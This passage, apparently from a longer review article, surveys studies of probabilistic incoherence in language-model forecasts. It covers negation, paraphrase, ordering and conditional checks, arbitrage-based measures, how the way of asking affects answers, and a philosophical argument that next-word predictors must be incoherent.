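Filbry and colleagues tested Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemma 4 31B and the older Qwen 2.5 32B on ten pairs of questions for negation and ten sets each for ordering and paraphrase. In separate chats, more than half of the sets failed for almost every combination of model and rule. Ten sets are too few to estimate a failure rate precisely. Six failures out of ten would be compatible with a true rate from about 26% to 88%.

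Some of the pairs are also not exact opposites. One question is whether Elon Musk will be "removed" as chief executive of Tesla before 2027, and its partner is whether he will still hold the post on 1 January 2027. If he resigned, the answer to both could be "no", so a forecaster could coherently give the two "yes" answers probabilities that total less than 100%.

*OptimismBench* (Cho and Koshiyama, 2026), a larger test, gave 16 models from eight developers 60 short scenarios about exams, business, health and other matters. Each model estimated the probability of a good outcome, such as passing an exam, and separately the probability of its opposite. The researchers repeated each question five to ten times and left out answers of exactly 50%. On average, the two probabilities added up to between 92.3% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 116.6% for GLM-4.7-flash, a small model from the Chinese company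 Zhipu. GPT-5.4 averaged 110%. Only Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6 averaged below 100%, and the other 14 models averaged above it.

The errors disappeared when the scenario stated the relevant probability. When the text said that 25% of applicants were accepted, every model repeated that figure and gave 75% as the probability of rejection. The models could evidently report complementary probabilities, but they made errors when they had to estimate the probabilities themselves.

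Cho and Koshiyama add a model's probabilities of success and failure, and call totals above 100% optimistic and totals below 100% pessimistic. These labels seem to be a mistake, because the total stays the same if the two probabilities swap places. A model that gives success 80% and failure 30% has the same total as one that gives success 30% and failure 80%. Their opening example is a model that gives a startup a 70% chance of success and a 15% chance of failure. Most people would call that optimistic, but its score, which is the total minus 100, is −15 and counts as pessimistic. The measurements are still evidence of incoherence, and they show that most of these models gave too much probability in total.

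In *Exploring the Potential for Large Language Models to Demonstrate Rational Probabilistic Beliefs*, Freedman and Toni (2025) also asked models about events and their opposites. According to Cho and Koshiyama, that paper reported the size of the incoherence but not whether the two probabilities added up to more or less than 100%. Averaging signed errors shows their overall direction but can hide their size, because a model whose totals alternate between 90% and 110% would average 100%.

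### Paraphrase

Paraphrase failures were about as common as negation failures for o1-mini, at 56% of market questions and 53% of news questions.

The same rewording can move different models' probabilities in opposite directions. In tests by Filbry and colleagues, rewording the India–Pakistan question raised Gemini's probability from 3% to 10% but lowered Gemma's from 20% to 10%.

True paraphrases are hard to find. In one pair from Filbry and colleagues, the first question is whether courts will "block" restrictions on postal ballots and the second is whether courts will "strike down" the restrictions. A court can block a rule temporarily without striking it down, so blocking is the broader event. Qwen gave 70% to blocking and 60% to striking down, which Filbry and colleagues list as a violation although it could be coherent. Gemini gave 30% to blocking and 35% to striking down, which is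 incoherent even if the questions differ in meaning, because a court that strikes down a rule has also blocked it.

A model may answer the same question differently each time, so some of the disagreement between its answers to paraphrases would occur even if the wording stayed the same. Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, measured this variation in GPT-3.5-turbo, GPT-4 and two sizes of Meta's LLaMA-2, all since replaced. They used 24 pairs of events. Half were about the weather in England on a random day in 2025, such as "rainy" and "cold", and half were about political and social changes, such as Britain or Greece leaving the EU. They asked each question five times at a temperature of 1.

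The answers varied most when their average was near 50% and least when it was near 0% or 100%, an upside-down U that also appears when people judge the same event repeatedly. Part of this shape is unavoidable, because the variance of numbers between 0 and 1 with average m cannot exceed m(1 − m), which is also an upside-down U. For example, answers that average 2% cannot vary much because none of them can fall below zero. The larger models' answers varied less overall.

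### Ordering

Gemini gave a 60% probability to Russia controlling at least 70% of the Donbass region of Ukraine at the end of October 2026, and an 80% probability to it controlling at least 75%. The second probability can't be higher than the first, because if Russia controls at least 75% of the region, it also controls at least 70%. An arbitrageur could buy the "at least 70%" contract for 0.60 and sell the "at least 75%" contract for 0.80, making 0.20 immediately. Whenever the arbitrageur has to pay out on the contract it sold, the contract it bought pays the same amount. If Russia controlled between 70% and 75%, the arbitrageur would gain another 1.

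Qwen made a similar error about Nvidia's share price. It gave a 30% chance that the price would close below $140 on some day in 2026, but a 60% chance that it would close below $130.

Filbry and colleagues asked about six thresholds in each series and counted the series as a violation if any two answers were in the wrong order. A series is therefore much more likely to fail than a single pair of answers. Six answers have five neighbouring pairs, and if each pair had an independent 13% chance of being reversed, about half the series would contain a reversal. A failure rate above 50% on these series is thus compatible with the much lower rates of 27% and 18% that Paleka and colleagues found for o1-mini on single pairs.

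### Conjunctions and disjunctions

Two of the checks in the table appeared earlier in the study by Zhu and Griffiths, who borrowed them from research on human judgment. They combined the answers about each pair of events into expressions that must equal zero if the answers are coherent, such as

P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B) − P(A or B) = 0,

P(A) + P(B and not A) − P(A or B) = 0.

The first expression, which has two positive and two negative terms, was close to zero on average when calculated from the models' answers. Expressions with one more positive term than negative, like the second, averaged above zero, and those with two more averaged about twice as far above. People's answers follow the same pattern. Someone who answered 50% to every question would also produce it, with values of 0, 0.5 and 1. The models' deviations were smaller than that, especially for larger models and at a temperature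 of zero.

Positive and negative errors cancel out, so an average near zero does not mean that the individual answers were coherent. The "and plus or" check tests the same rule as the expression that averaged close to zero, yet o1-mini failed it on 65% of market questions, its highest failure rate on any check.

The best-known conjunction error is to rate "A and B" as more probable than A alone. Psychologists study it with a puzzle that Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published in 1983. It describes Linda, a bright and outspoken philosophy graduate who cares about social justice, and asks whether she is more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement. The second option cannot be more likely, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, but Tversky and Kahneman found that 85% of participants chose it, as *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility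 of Rule-based Models* (2018) reports.

Choosing the wrong option in the Linda puzzle is different from stating incoherent probabilities. The puzzle asks which of two statements is more probable, and a reader might take "Linda is a bank teller" to imply that she isn't a feminist. A model may also have seen the puzzle and its solution many times in training. In a numerical test, the model gives a probability for each statement separately, and the tester compares the numbers.

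In numerical tests, recent models seldom make this error. Cho and Koshiyama gave 50 items about short invented scenarios to five models (Gemini Flash 3, Mistral Large and three Claude models), and each model rated a conjunction above one of its parts in at most 10% of cases. Across ten languages, the rate was 0.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 8.5% for the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. The 24% failure rate for o1-mini on the "and" check is higher, but that check uses questions about real future events, and a model also fails it by giving the conjunction too *low* a probability.

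### Do models recognize the puzzle or the rule?

Getting the Linda problem right may only show that a model recognizes it. Jiang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *A Peek into Token Bias*, tested nine models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus, on new problems with the same structure. They made two versions of each prompt that differed only in details that should not affect the answer. They counted how often a model got only the first version right and how often it got only the second right. If the details made no difference, the two counts should be about equal.

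One set of 400 problems changed the extra detail in the conjunction. In one problem, Kai is a community leader who is passionate about preserving his cultural heritage. The options are that he works in law enforcement, or that he works in law enforcement and "participates in cultural preservation organizations". In the altered version, the extra detail is that he "learns to play the ukulele". Almost all the models did worse when the extra detail fitted the description, as people do.

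In a test with 500 problems, the prompt included the Linda problem as a worked example. Changing the name in the example from Linda to Bob made every model less accurate on the problem that followed, although the logic was the same. The models also did worse when the problem itself used a famous name, such as Taylor Swift, instead of an ordinary one, such as Lauren. Surface wording could therefore produce correct answers as well as incorrect ones. These models are all out of date, but later tests have found similar effects.

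*Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (2025) altered the Linda problem by adding to her description that she is active in the feminist movement. The question was whether she is more likely to be a bank teller or to be active in the feminist movement. The description gives the answer, but OpenAI's o1 model responded with the solution to the original puzzle. This single example does not show how often the mistake occurs.

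The most extreme result comes from *Are AI Decision Models Biased?* (2026), which tested an AI decision model called Jev on two wordings of the problem, the original and an edited one. In both, the correct answer was that the person has a certain occupation, not that the person has that occupation and also belongs to an activist group. Jev answered correctly in all 500 trials with the original wording and incorrectly in all 500 with the edited one, regardless of the order of the options. Because all 1,000 trials used the same problem, they show how much an edit can matter but provide little evidence of how often Jev would fail on other problems.

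### Conditional probability

A conditional question asks how likely event B is if event A happens. The probability that both happen must equal the probability of A times the probability of B given A. A model breaks this rule if it gives A a probability of 50%, B given A 40%, and both events 30%, because the first two probabilities imply 20% for both.

An arbitrageur can exploit the difference by making three bets:

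- sell one contract on both events for 0.30
- buy one contract on B given A for 0.40, with the money returned if A does not happen
- buy 0.4 of a contract on A for 0.20

The arbitrageur makes a profit of 0.10 in every case. If A does not happen, it keeps the 0.30, gets back the 0.40 and loses the 0.20. If A happens without B, it keeps the 0.30, loses the 0.40 and gains 0.20 on the contract for A. If both happen, it pays 1 on the contract it sold and receives 1 and 0.40 on the others.

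Paleka and colleagues found that o1-mini failed this check on 41% of market questions and 66% of news questions. Another of their checks tests whether an event's probability equals the weighted average of its probabilities given a condition and given the opposite. In one set of questions, the model gives the probability that the space industry's annual revenue will exceed $1 trillion by the end of 2027, the probability that the Democrats will win the House of Representatives in 2026, and the probability of reaching the revenue target if they win and if they don't. If the Democrats have a 60% chance of winning, and the target has a probability of 20% if they win and 10% if they lose, its overall probability must be 0.6 × 20% + 0.4 × 10% = 16%. On sets like this, o1-mini failed nearly half the time.

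Cho and Koshiyama ran a related test, adding progressively stronger evidence for or against an outcome. The five models moved their estimates in the wrong direction in 27% to 47% of cases. This suggests that the models used evidence unreliably, but it does not by itself violate the probability axioms. The axioms do not determine which facts make an outcome more likely, so the test depends on the researchers' judgment about that.

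### Confidence that is calibrated but incoherent

The tests so far mostly concern future or invented events. Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026), in *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*, instead examined how confident a model is in its answers to factual questions. Matta and colleagues call their set of tests CoherenceBench. It has three parts:

- *structural coherence*: whether the confidences obey the rules of probability
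- *faithfulness*: whether rewording a question or answer leaves the confidence unchanged
- *usefulness*: whether the confidences are calibrated and are higher for correct answers than for incorrect ones

Their main argument is that calibration does not ensure coherence, as the football forecasts illustrated earlier. A model that gets 40% of questions right and always reports 40% confidence is calibrated, but if it gives five different answers to one question, its confidences add up to 200%.

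The main experiment measured the confidence of a 30-billion-parameter Qwen reasoning model in three ways. In the first, the model stated its confidence as a number. In the second, it judged whether its answer was true, and its confidence was read from the token probabilities. In the third, called SliCK, the model answered the question 16 times, and its confidence was the share of answers that agreed.

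The first two methods, stated numbers and token probabilities, gave values close to 100% for almost everything. The researchers collected the different answers the model gave to each of 1,500 factual questions and added up its confidence in them. The totals should have been 1 but were off by an average of 5.1 for stated numbers and 4.1 for token probabilities. Stated numbers seemed to do well on some other checks, but only because a model that is always certain will rarely violate them. For example, if every confidence is 1, the product rule holds automatically because 1 × 1 = 1.

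These two methods were also badly calibrated, with errors of 0.78 and 0.70 on a scale where zero is perfect, so they are poor examples of confidence that looks calibrated but is incoherent. SliCK is a better example. Its calibration error was 0.25, and it separated correct answers from incorrect ones much better. Its totals are always exactly 1 because its confidences are shares of a set of answers, but it failed the ordering check on 31% of questions.

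That check used two-step questions, such as "Who is the wife of the film's director?" The researchers compared the model's confidence on the full question with its confidence after it was told who the director was. They reason that giving the first step makes the question easier, so confidence should not fall.

But confidence can fall for a good reason. A model might be 90% sure that the director was someone famous whose wife it can name. If it then learned that the director was someone obscure, a coherent reasoner in its place would become much less confident about the wife's name, so the 31% probably includes some answers that break no rule. The product check has the same problem, because it leaves out the chance that the model reaches its answer through a wrong first step. Chance can also reverse the order of two similar confidences, since with 16 samples a true share of one half has a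 standard error of 0.125.

The paraphrase results are easier to interpret. Across 1,500 facts, SliCK's confidence differed by an average of 0.16 between two phrasings of the same fact, although sampling noise must account for some of this difference too.

Matta and colleagues also ran smaller tests, with 200 questions per task, on nine other models. Telling Meta's LLaMA-3-8B to think step by step reduced its average error on the product check from 0.244 to 0.144. The instruction hardly changed the effect of rewording a question, which fell from 0.498 to 0.488.

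## How much does the way of asking matter?

Besides the wording of a question, a tester chooses which questions share a chat, what background information to supply and how the model must answer. These choices can move the arbitrage profit available against the same model from almost zero to about ten times its usual level. Andrews and Sarkar measured several of these effects in an experiment with 365,100 answers about stock returns.

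### Fourteen questions about one stock

The experiment used 50 trading dates between August and December 2025, with two stocks for each date, or 100 "stock-days" in all. Each prompt listed a stock's previous 60 daily returns, scaled by their standard deviation, and normally left out the company's name. The next day's scaled return could fall below −1, from −1 to 0, from 0 to 1, or above 1. These four ranges can be combined into 2⁴ = 16 events. Leaving out the impossible event and the certain one gives 14 questions, and the model answered each in a separate session, as if 14 different users had asked them.

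GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, had the lowest average arbitrage profit, at 0.0021 per unit of total stake. The profit was at least 0.001 on 48 of the 100 stock-days and at least 0.01 on six. Mistral Small 3.2 had the highest average, at 0.199. The other 13 models came in between:

- Claude Sonnet 5, Fable 5, Opus 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 4.7
- GPT-5.6 Luna, Sol and Terra
- Gemini 3.5 Flash
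- the open-weight models GPT-OSS-20B, Qwen3-235B, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Llama 4 Maverick

None of the commercial models, then, matched the average of an open model that came out in August 2025.

A negation check would give a profit of 0.0021 if the probabilities of an event and its opposite added up to 100.4%, and 0.199 if they added up to about 140%. A forecaster who answers 50% to all 14 questions gives the four ranges a total of 200%, so an arbitrageur can sell a quarter of a contract on each, collect 0.50 and pay out 0.25. Mistral Small 3.2 was only a little more coherent than this forecaster.

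The difference in profit was statistically significant for 101 of the 105 pairs of models. Accuracy varied much less, with average Brier scores between 0.197 and 0.216, but the more coherent models tended to be more accurate.

Questions about stock returns suit this kind of test because the logical relations between them are known exactly, so the linear program finds every inconsistency among the answers. But they are unusual forecasting questions. The prompt contains 60 past returns, and a model could give coherent answers, apart from rounding, by reporting how often those returns fell in each range. A forecaster can't get the probability of a court ruling or a war by counting in this way. The low arbitrage profits against the best models, and the ranking of the models, may therefore not carry over to such questions.

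The past returns are a less obvious guide to returns years ahead. When Andrews and Sarkar asked about a single day's return two, five or ten years ahead, the average profits were 0.0080, 0.0070 and 0.0077, more than three times GPT-OSS-120B's figure for the next day.

### Linking two stocks or several days

The remaining experiments in the study used only GPT-OSS-120B. In one, the prompt showed the returns of two stocks, and the model answered the 14 questions about each stock and 16 joint questions, such as how likely it was that both would fall below −1. Even without the joint questions, showing the second stock's returns made the answers about the first stock less coherent. Adding the joint questions raised the average profit by another 0.0024, more than the entire profit in the original test. Questions that linked returns on different days had a similar effect.

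Some of this increase was inevitable, since extra questions can raise the arbitrage profit but never lower it. Andrews and Sarkar therefore also compared sets of equal size, each with four questions about one stock and four joint questions. In a "linked" set, the joint questions split one event into all its parts. For example, they might cover stock A falling below −1 while stock B lands in each of its four ranges. Those four probabilities must add up to the probability that stock A falls below −1. In a "dispersed" set, the joint questions concerned different ranges of stock A, so their answers did not have to add up in this way. The profit was 0.001 higher for the linked sets, and 0.002 higher in a similar comparison across two days.

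The difference comes from how far the arbitrageur could exploit the answers, not from the model answering linked questions worse. The linked and dispersed sets for two stocks use the same 16 joint questions equally often, and the model saw only one question at a time. A dispersed set can contain the same errors as a linked one without allowing any bet that profits from them. GPT-OSS-120B's score of 0.0021 is therefore a lower limit on its incoherence about these stocks, because it covers only the conflicts that 14 questions can expose.

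In the experiments with several days, each prompt began by asking the model to consider returns over a certain number of days, even when the question concerned only the next day. Oddly, the next-day forecasts were significantly more coherent when this introduction mentioned three days than when it mentioned two.

### Extra information and irrelevant remarks

Adding a table of how many of the 60 returns fell in each range made the forecasts more coherent. Telling the model to count the returns itself, use the proportions as starting estimates and then apply its judgment made the forecasts much less coherent, even though correct counts would match the table. This may be because the model had to count and adjust again in every session and could do either differently each time, but the experiment did not test this explanation.

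Giving the company's name also raised the arbitrage profit, and giving a news headline about the company raised it more. Either could help a forecaster, but a coherent forecaster would revise all 14 answers together, because news that makes a large gain more likely must make some other outcome less likely. Giving a forecasting agent the latest news may make its forecasts better informed but less coherent.

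Andrews and Sarkar also tried seven prompts that included a remark from the person asking for the forecast. The arbitrage profit rose most, about tenfold, when the person said "I'm feeling really optimistic about this" or said they knew little about forecasting but had a gut feeling of around 70%. It also rose significantly when the person said they had drunk coffee that morning, had a phone battery at 70%, were scared about the stock, or had invested about 10% of their savings in the company.

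A small change in each answer can produce an increase of that size. Suppose a coherent forecaster moves every answer one twentieth of the way towards 70%, so that 30% becomes 32%. The probabilities of the four ranges now add up to 0.95 × 100% + 4 × 3.5% = 109%. An arbitrageur who sells a quarter of a contract on each range collects 0.2725 and pays out 0.25, for a profit of 0.0225. Hardly anyone would notice a change of two percentage points in one forecast, but the changes add up when every answer moves in the same direction.

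These increases look large partly because GPT-OSS-120B started out so coherent. Ten times the usual arbitrage profit against it is still only about a tenth of the profit against Mistral Small 3.2 with no remark. The experiment doesn't show whether a less coherent model would react as strongly.

Commercial models respond to added context. Cho and Koshiyama added one positive or negative sentence to the scenarios they gave GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet. A positive sentence raised the models' estimates by 13 to 15 percentage points, and a negative one lowered them by 7 to 10. The added sentence may be real evidence, so such shifts can be coherent, but only if the probability of the opposite event changes by the same amount in the other direction.

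### Asking related questions together

So far in the stock experiment, the model has answered one question per session, which is called *separate elicitation*. In *joint elicitation*, it answers related questions in one conversation. The arbitrage profit fell when Andrews and Sarkar asked about an event and its opposite in the same prompt, but rose when they paired less closely related questions. Asking all 14 questions at once reduced the profit to about the level that rounding alone would produce. GPT-OSS-120B could evidently make these answers consistent when it saw all the questions.

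Filbry and colleagues found a similar difference with questions about politics, technology and the economy. They based their 30 sets on ForecastBench, a collection of questions for testing AI forecasters. Most of the sets failed when the questions were asked in separate chats. When each question instead followed the earlier questions and answers in the same chat, the failure rate fell to 10% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and to one set in 30 for Gemma 4 31B. Qwen 2.5 32B also improved markedly.

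Thirty sets are enough to show a drop this large but not to rank the models. Three failures in 30 are compatible with a true failure rate of 2% to 27%, and one failure with a rate of up to 17%, so Gemma may be no more coherent than Gemini. The questions were also not a random sample of what people ask.

The following answers all came from separate chats.

| Model | First question | Answer | Second question | Answer | What coherence requires |
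|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 32B | Will a Democrat win the US presidency in 2028? | 60% | Will anyone other than a Democrat win it? | 50% | The answers total 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Will Nvidia's share price close below $150 on any day in 2026? | 80% | Will it close below $140? | 90% | The second answer is no higher than the first |
| Gemma 4 31B | Will courts block restrictions on postal ballots before the 2028 election? | 60% | Will courts strike down the restrictions before then? | 70% | The second answer is no higher than the first |

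Each pair gives an arbitrage profit of 0.05. Filbry and colleagues treat the two court questions as paraphrases, although blocking is the broader event. Gemma's answers are still incoherent, because it gave the narrower event the higher probability.

Six of the ten paraphrase pairs seem to mean the same thing. For instance, Elon Musk becomes a trillionaire exactly when his net worth crosses $1 trillion. Besides the court questions, one other pair clearly differs, asking whether Nvidia's share price will "close below" $100 and whether it will "dip under" $100. A share can dip during the day and recover before the close. The remaining two pairs are loose paraphrases. One replaces "the US stock market" with the S&P 500 index, and the other replaces refuelling a Starship in orbit with transferring propellant between two Starships. A coherent forecaster could give different answers to the two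 questions in any of these four pairs, so the test probably overstates the number of paraphrase failures in separate chats. In a joint chat, a model can pass by repeating its previous answer, even where the two questions differ.

Joint elicitation also makes the negation check much easier to pass. Once the model has given its first answer, it can subtract that from 100% to get the second. This makes the pair coherent but doesn't settle which probability is right. Suppose Gemini is asked first about a Democratic win, answers 50%, and then gives 50% for any other result. In another chat, it gets the questions in the opposite order and gives 55% for any other result and then 45% for a Democratic win. Each chat is coherent, but the probability of a Democratic win differs between them, so an arbitrageur who can bet in both still has a sure profit.

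In *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, Jhang (2026) designed a comparison of separate and joint elicitation for newer models, including GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. The models estimate the probabilities of A, B, "B and A" and "B or A", either in four separate calls or in one. Jhang points out that separate answers include random variation between calls, while a joint prompt shows the models how the events are logically related, so either difference could cause a gap between the conditions.

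More coherent probabilities are not necessarily more accurate. In another of Jhang's experiments, the models gave probabilities for three options that covered every possibility. Asking for all three in one response and rescaling them to total 100% improved one measure of error, but the experiment did not confirm that accuracy improved.

Andrews and Sarkar do not expect ordinary users to ask 14 related questions at once. An agent's designer could arrange this by having the model state a full probability distribution and calculating every other answer from it. This works for four ranges of a stock return, but it is harder when the agent doesn't know which questions will come up later. An agent that spreads its questions over several chats or models loses the benefit of asking them together.

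### Changing the form of the answer

A single model can also give conflicting probabilities when the form of the answer changes. *Beyond Calibration* (2026) tested Jev, the decision model whose answers to the Linda problem reversed after an edit. For questions with three possible answers, the study asked a separate yes-or-no question about each answer and also offered all three as a multiple-choice question. The three "yes" probabilities added up to 1.14 on average, while the multiple-choice system always divides a total of 1 among the options. The two methods' probabilities for the same answer differed by 0.09 on average. A program that mixes probabilities from both methods could therefore contradict itself even if each method were perfectly repeatable.

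Dragonevskiy compared answer formats in four small models to find out whether such models were incoherent enough for training against an arbitrageur to be worthwhile. Three were Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters, and the fourth was the 3-billion-parameter SmolLM3. Each model answered questions about real facts, such as capitals and mountain heights, and about invented objects. The questions were asked in three formats: yes or no in Russian, true or false in English, and a numbered choice in Russian. Dragonevskiy read the probabilities from the model's predictions for the first token of the answer.

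Before the test, Dragonevskiy wrote that the project should be abandoned if the median arbitrage profit within a single format was below 0.05 for every model. The medians were 0.024 for the smallest Qwen model, 0.000 for the middle one, 0.0001 for the largest and 0.019 for SmolLM3. By that criterion, incoherence within one format was negligible. The criterion was recorded in a dated project file rather than an outside registry, but this matters less than usual because the result went against the project.

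But the median is zero whenever at least half of the question sets are coherent, however bad the others are. The largest Qwen model was also close to certain about most of its answers, right or wrong, and constant certainty satisfies several of the rules automatically, as with the confidence scores discussed earlier. Results were much worse for negation alone than overall. For the smallest model, the median profit from a statement and its negation was 0.47 in the Russian yes-or-no format. The maximum for a negation check is 0.5, so the model was giving both statements a probability near 100%, or both near zero.

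The conflicts *between* formats were larger. Comparing the Russian yes-or-no answers with the English true-or-false answers gave these results:

| Model | Average arbitrage profit | Share of statements with a profit above 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion parameters | 0.151 | 25% |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 0.021 | 4% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 0.064 | 13% |
| SmolLM3, 3 billion | 0.070 | 7.5% |

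The profit is half the difference between the two probabilities, so the smallest model's answers differed by an average of 30 percentage points. The 7-billion-parameter model was almost perfectly coherent about capitals and about which of two people was older, but much less coherent about mountains and rivers, where the median profit from negations and rewordings was 0.43 and 0.48.

Dragonevskiy made this comparison only after seeing that the planned test had found little, so it is exploratory. The comparison also changes both the language and the answer options, so a difference could come from either. Much larger models may be less sensitive to both.

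Errors in reading the answers can look like incoherence. In Dragonevskiy's first run, the Cyrillic letter labelling one of the options coincided with the first token of the Russian word for "true". This reversed the recorded answers, and Dragonevskiy discarded the run. If a model gives a statement 90% in two formats and the software records one of them as 10%, the measured arbitrage profit is 0.40, although the model was consistent. In another case, a template for reasoning models used up the first token of the answer. The table above leaves out the numbered-choice format because its answers hardly correlated with those in the other formats and flipped when an irrelevant sentence came first.

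Dragonevskiy's safeguard excluded an answer if less than half of the next-token probability was on recognized answers. It caught none of the three errors, which were noticed only because they produced suspicious profits between formats. A tester who finds a large profit between formats should check the software before attributing the profit to the model. Written probabilities avoid these errors because anyone can read what the model wrote.

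### Does it help to ask again?

Averaging a model's answers over several runs removes most random errors, because probabilities that are too high in some runs offset those that are too low in others. The arbitrage profit against the averaged answers can never exceed the average profit against the separate runs. When Andrews and Sarkar averaged up to five runs of GPT-OSS-120B, the profit fell only modestly, because 95% of the model's answers were identical in all five runs and averaging left most of the inconsistencies in place.

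Asking for several estimates in a single response is not a good substitute. In an experiment by Jhang, asking for a weight for each estimate widened the gap between answers to differently framed versions of the same question by 3.9 percentage points.

Rewording the question brings out more variation. In *Latent Coherence*, Potash (2026) used three wordings to test seven recent models, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5. In one kind of problem, the prompt contains reports about a claim and the past record of their source. In five separate calls, the model estimates the probability that the claim is true, that the source is careful, that the source is careless, that the claim is true if the source is careful, and that the claim is true if the source is careless.

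The direct estimate should equal the weighted average of the estimates for a careful and a careless source, by the same rule as in the earlier example about the space industry's revenue. If the weighted average is 74% and the direct estimate is 80%, the gap is 6 percentage points, or about 0.34 in log-odds, the scale that Potash uses.

Some of that gap may disappear when the wording changes. Potash separates this variation from a *persistent* gap that remains under every wording. Let r̄ be the average gap over the three wordings of one problem, and σ² the variance between wordings. Averaging three noisy values leaves a third of their variance, so

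persistent gap = √(average of r̄² − σ²/3),

or zero if the quantity under the root is negative. The table gives the results in log-odds. The persistent gap can exceed the average gap because squaring gives more weight to large errors, and because Potash calculated it from a partly different set of questions.

| Model | Average gap | Persistent gap | Variation between wordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.16 |
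| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.12 | 0.00 | 0.34 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 0.15 | 0.27 | 0.30 |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.51 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.26 | 0.28 | 0.50 |
| GLM 5.3 | 0.26 | 0.11 | 0.53 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.37 | 0.35 | 0.64 |

GLM and Gemini have the same average gap, but averaging over several wordings would reduce GLM's more. GLM's errors mostly scatter around zero as the wording changes, while many of Gemini's stay on the same side of zero. For Claude Opus, Grok and GLM, the gap that remains across wordings is small enough, given the number of problems, to be compatible with zero.

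The average gap was 1.5 percentage points for GPT-6.1 Sol and 1.9 for Claude Opus 5.5. Nearly all the models also passed simple checks, such as whether the probabilities of an event and its opposite added up to one. By contrast, o1-mini failed the negation check more than half the time, but its questions were harder to answer consistently because it had to forecast real events from memory, whereas Potash put the relevant evidence in every prompt.

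The form of the evidence made a large difference. When the prompt stated every probability and the problem was a plain calculation, the average gap in the synthetic problems was at most 0.055 for every model. The gap was largest when the prompt used phrases such as "most sources are careful" and the claim was true only if several connected statements were all true, reaching 0.64 for Gemini 3.8 Flash and 0.80 for Claude Haiku 5.5. Verbal descriptions alone were not enough to cause gaps this large, since the same two models had gaps of only 0.075 and 0.11 when they had to diagnose which of three faults a machine had from a similarly worded inspection log.

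## Why do language models state incoherent probabilities?

Researchers have attributed incoherent probabilities to the design of language models, the text they learn from, and each chat's lack of access to other chats. If the design is at fault, better models of the same design will not help. Each explanation also predicts when stated probabilities should conflict, so existing experiments can test it.

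### Does predicting the next word guarantee incoherence?

The philosopher Goldstein, in *LLMs Can Never Be Ideally Rational*, argues that next-word predictors are bound to state incoherent probabilities, however large they are. When someone asks how likely an event is, the model assigns a probability to each possible answer, such as "10%" or "30%". The software then either picks the most likely answer (greedy selection) or draws one at random according to those probabilities. Goldstein argues that the answer the model rates most likely can differ from the one a reasonable forecaster would give.

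One example uses two events that cannot both happen, such as a Green win and a Liberal win. The model is uncertain which of three hypotheses about their probabilities is right.

| | Weight the model gives it | Green wins | Liberals win | One of the two wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hypothesis 1 | 40% | 30% | 40% | 70% |
| Hypothesis 2 | 30% | 10% | 20% | 30% |
| Hypothesis 3 | 30% | 20% | 10% | 30% |
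| Likeliest answer | | 30% | 40% | 30% |
| Weighted average | | 21% | 25% | 46% |

Each of the three hypotheses is coherent. They give different probabilities for a Green win, so the most likely answer is the one from hypothesis 1, which has the most weight. The same is true for a Liberal win. But hypotheses 2 and 3 both give a 30% chance that one or the other wins, and together they outweigh hypothesis 1. The model therefore answers 30% for Green, 40% for Liberal and 30% for either. An arbitrageur sells the model the two separate contracts for a total of 0.70, buys the combined contract from it for 0.30, and keeps 0.40 whoever wins, or about 0.133 per unit of total stake.

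A person with the same doubts would report the weighted averages, which are coherent because averaging coherent probabilities always gives coherent ones. Picking the most popular answer to each question can produce incoherent probabilities.

With greedy selection, the argument needs three premises:

- *Semantic coherence*: the probabilities of the answers depend on what the questions mean, and fit together as if they came from one set of weighted hypotheses.
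- *Uncertainty*: the leading hypothesis has a weight below one half.
- *Richness*: for some pair of events, the other hypotheses disagree about each event but agree about the combination, and the leading hypothesis disagrees with them.

Goldstein says that drawing answers at random makes incoherence worse, because the model can then give different answers to the same question. That is true of any one set of answers. But over many draws, the answers in his example would average 21%, 25% and 46%, so averaging would remove the incoherence.

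Goldstein defends semantic coherence as something an ideally rational model would have, and real models have it only in part. The guarantee of incoherence, however, depends mainly on the premise that the model is uncertain which answer to give. A model could be very unsure who will win and still put nearly all its probability on the answers "21%", "25%" and "46%". It would then satisfy semantic coherence and state coherent probabilities. Goldstein replies that training discourages this, because people's writing contains varied figures and training methods penalize extreme predictions. These are reasons to expect uncertainty about the answer, but they do not prove it, and he grants that a model without it may be conceptually possible. The claim that models never state coherent probabilities is therefore too strong.

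The uncertainty premise also fails in at least one experiment. Andrews and Sarkar found that 95% of GPT-OSS-120B's answers about stock returns were identical in all five runs. If the most likely answer to each question had a probability below one half, five independent draws would agree on at most one question in 16. The model put nearly all its probability on one number for most questions, yet those numbers still conflicted with each other. A semantically coherent model could not give conflicting answers with such high probability, so this incoherence must come from something that Goldstein's idealization leaves out.

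GPT-OSS-120B reasons before it answers, which may be why its answers vary so little. A reasoning model can write down several hypotheses, calculate the weighted average itself or with a program, and then copy the result. By the time it copies the result, one answer is far more likely than the rest. A model with reasoning and tools is therefore no longer guaranteed to be incoherent, but it still can be, since it may generate different hypotheses in another chat.

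More reasoning does not seem to make models more coherent. The two most coherent models in Potash's test, GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, used 400 to 500 tokens of reasoning per answer. Gemini 3.8 Flash, GLM 5.3 and Grok 4.7 used 4,400 to 7,200 and were less coherent. The models ran at different effort settings, so this comparison is rough. But when Potash compared rewordings of one question within a single model, longer reasoning was not associated with smaller gaps either.

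Goldstein accepts that his argument does not apply within a single conversation. If the model has already given probabilities of 30% and 40% for two mutually exclusive events and is certain of the addition rule, it can only answer 70% for the probability that one or the other happens.

### Do models misunderstand "not"?

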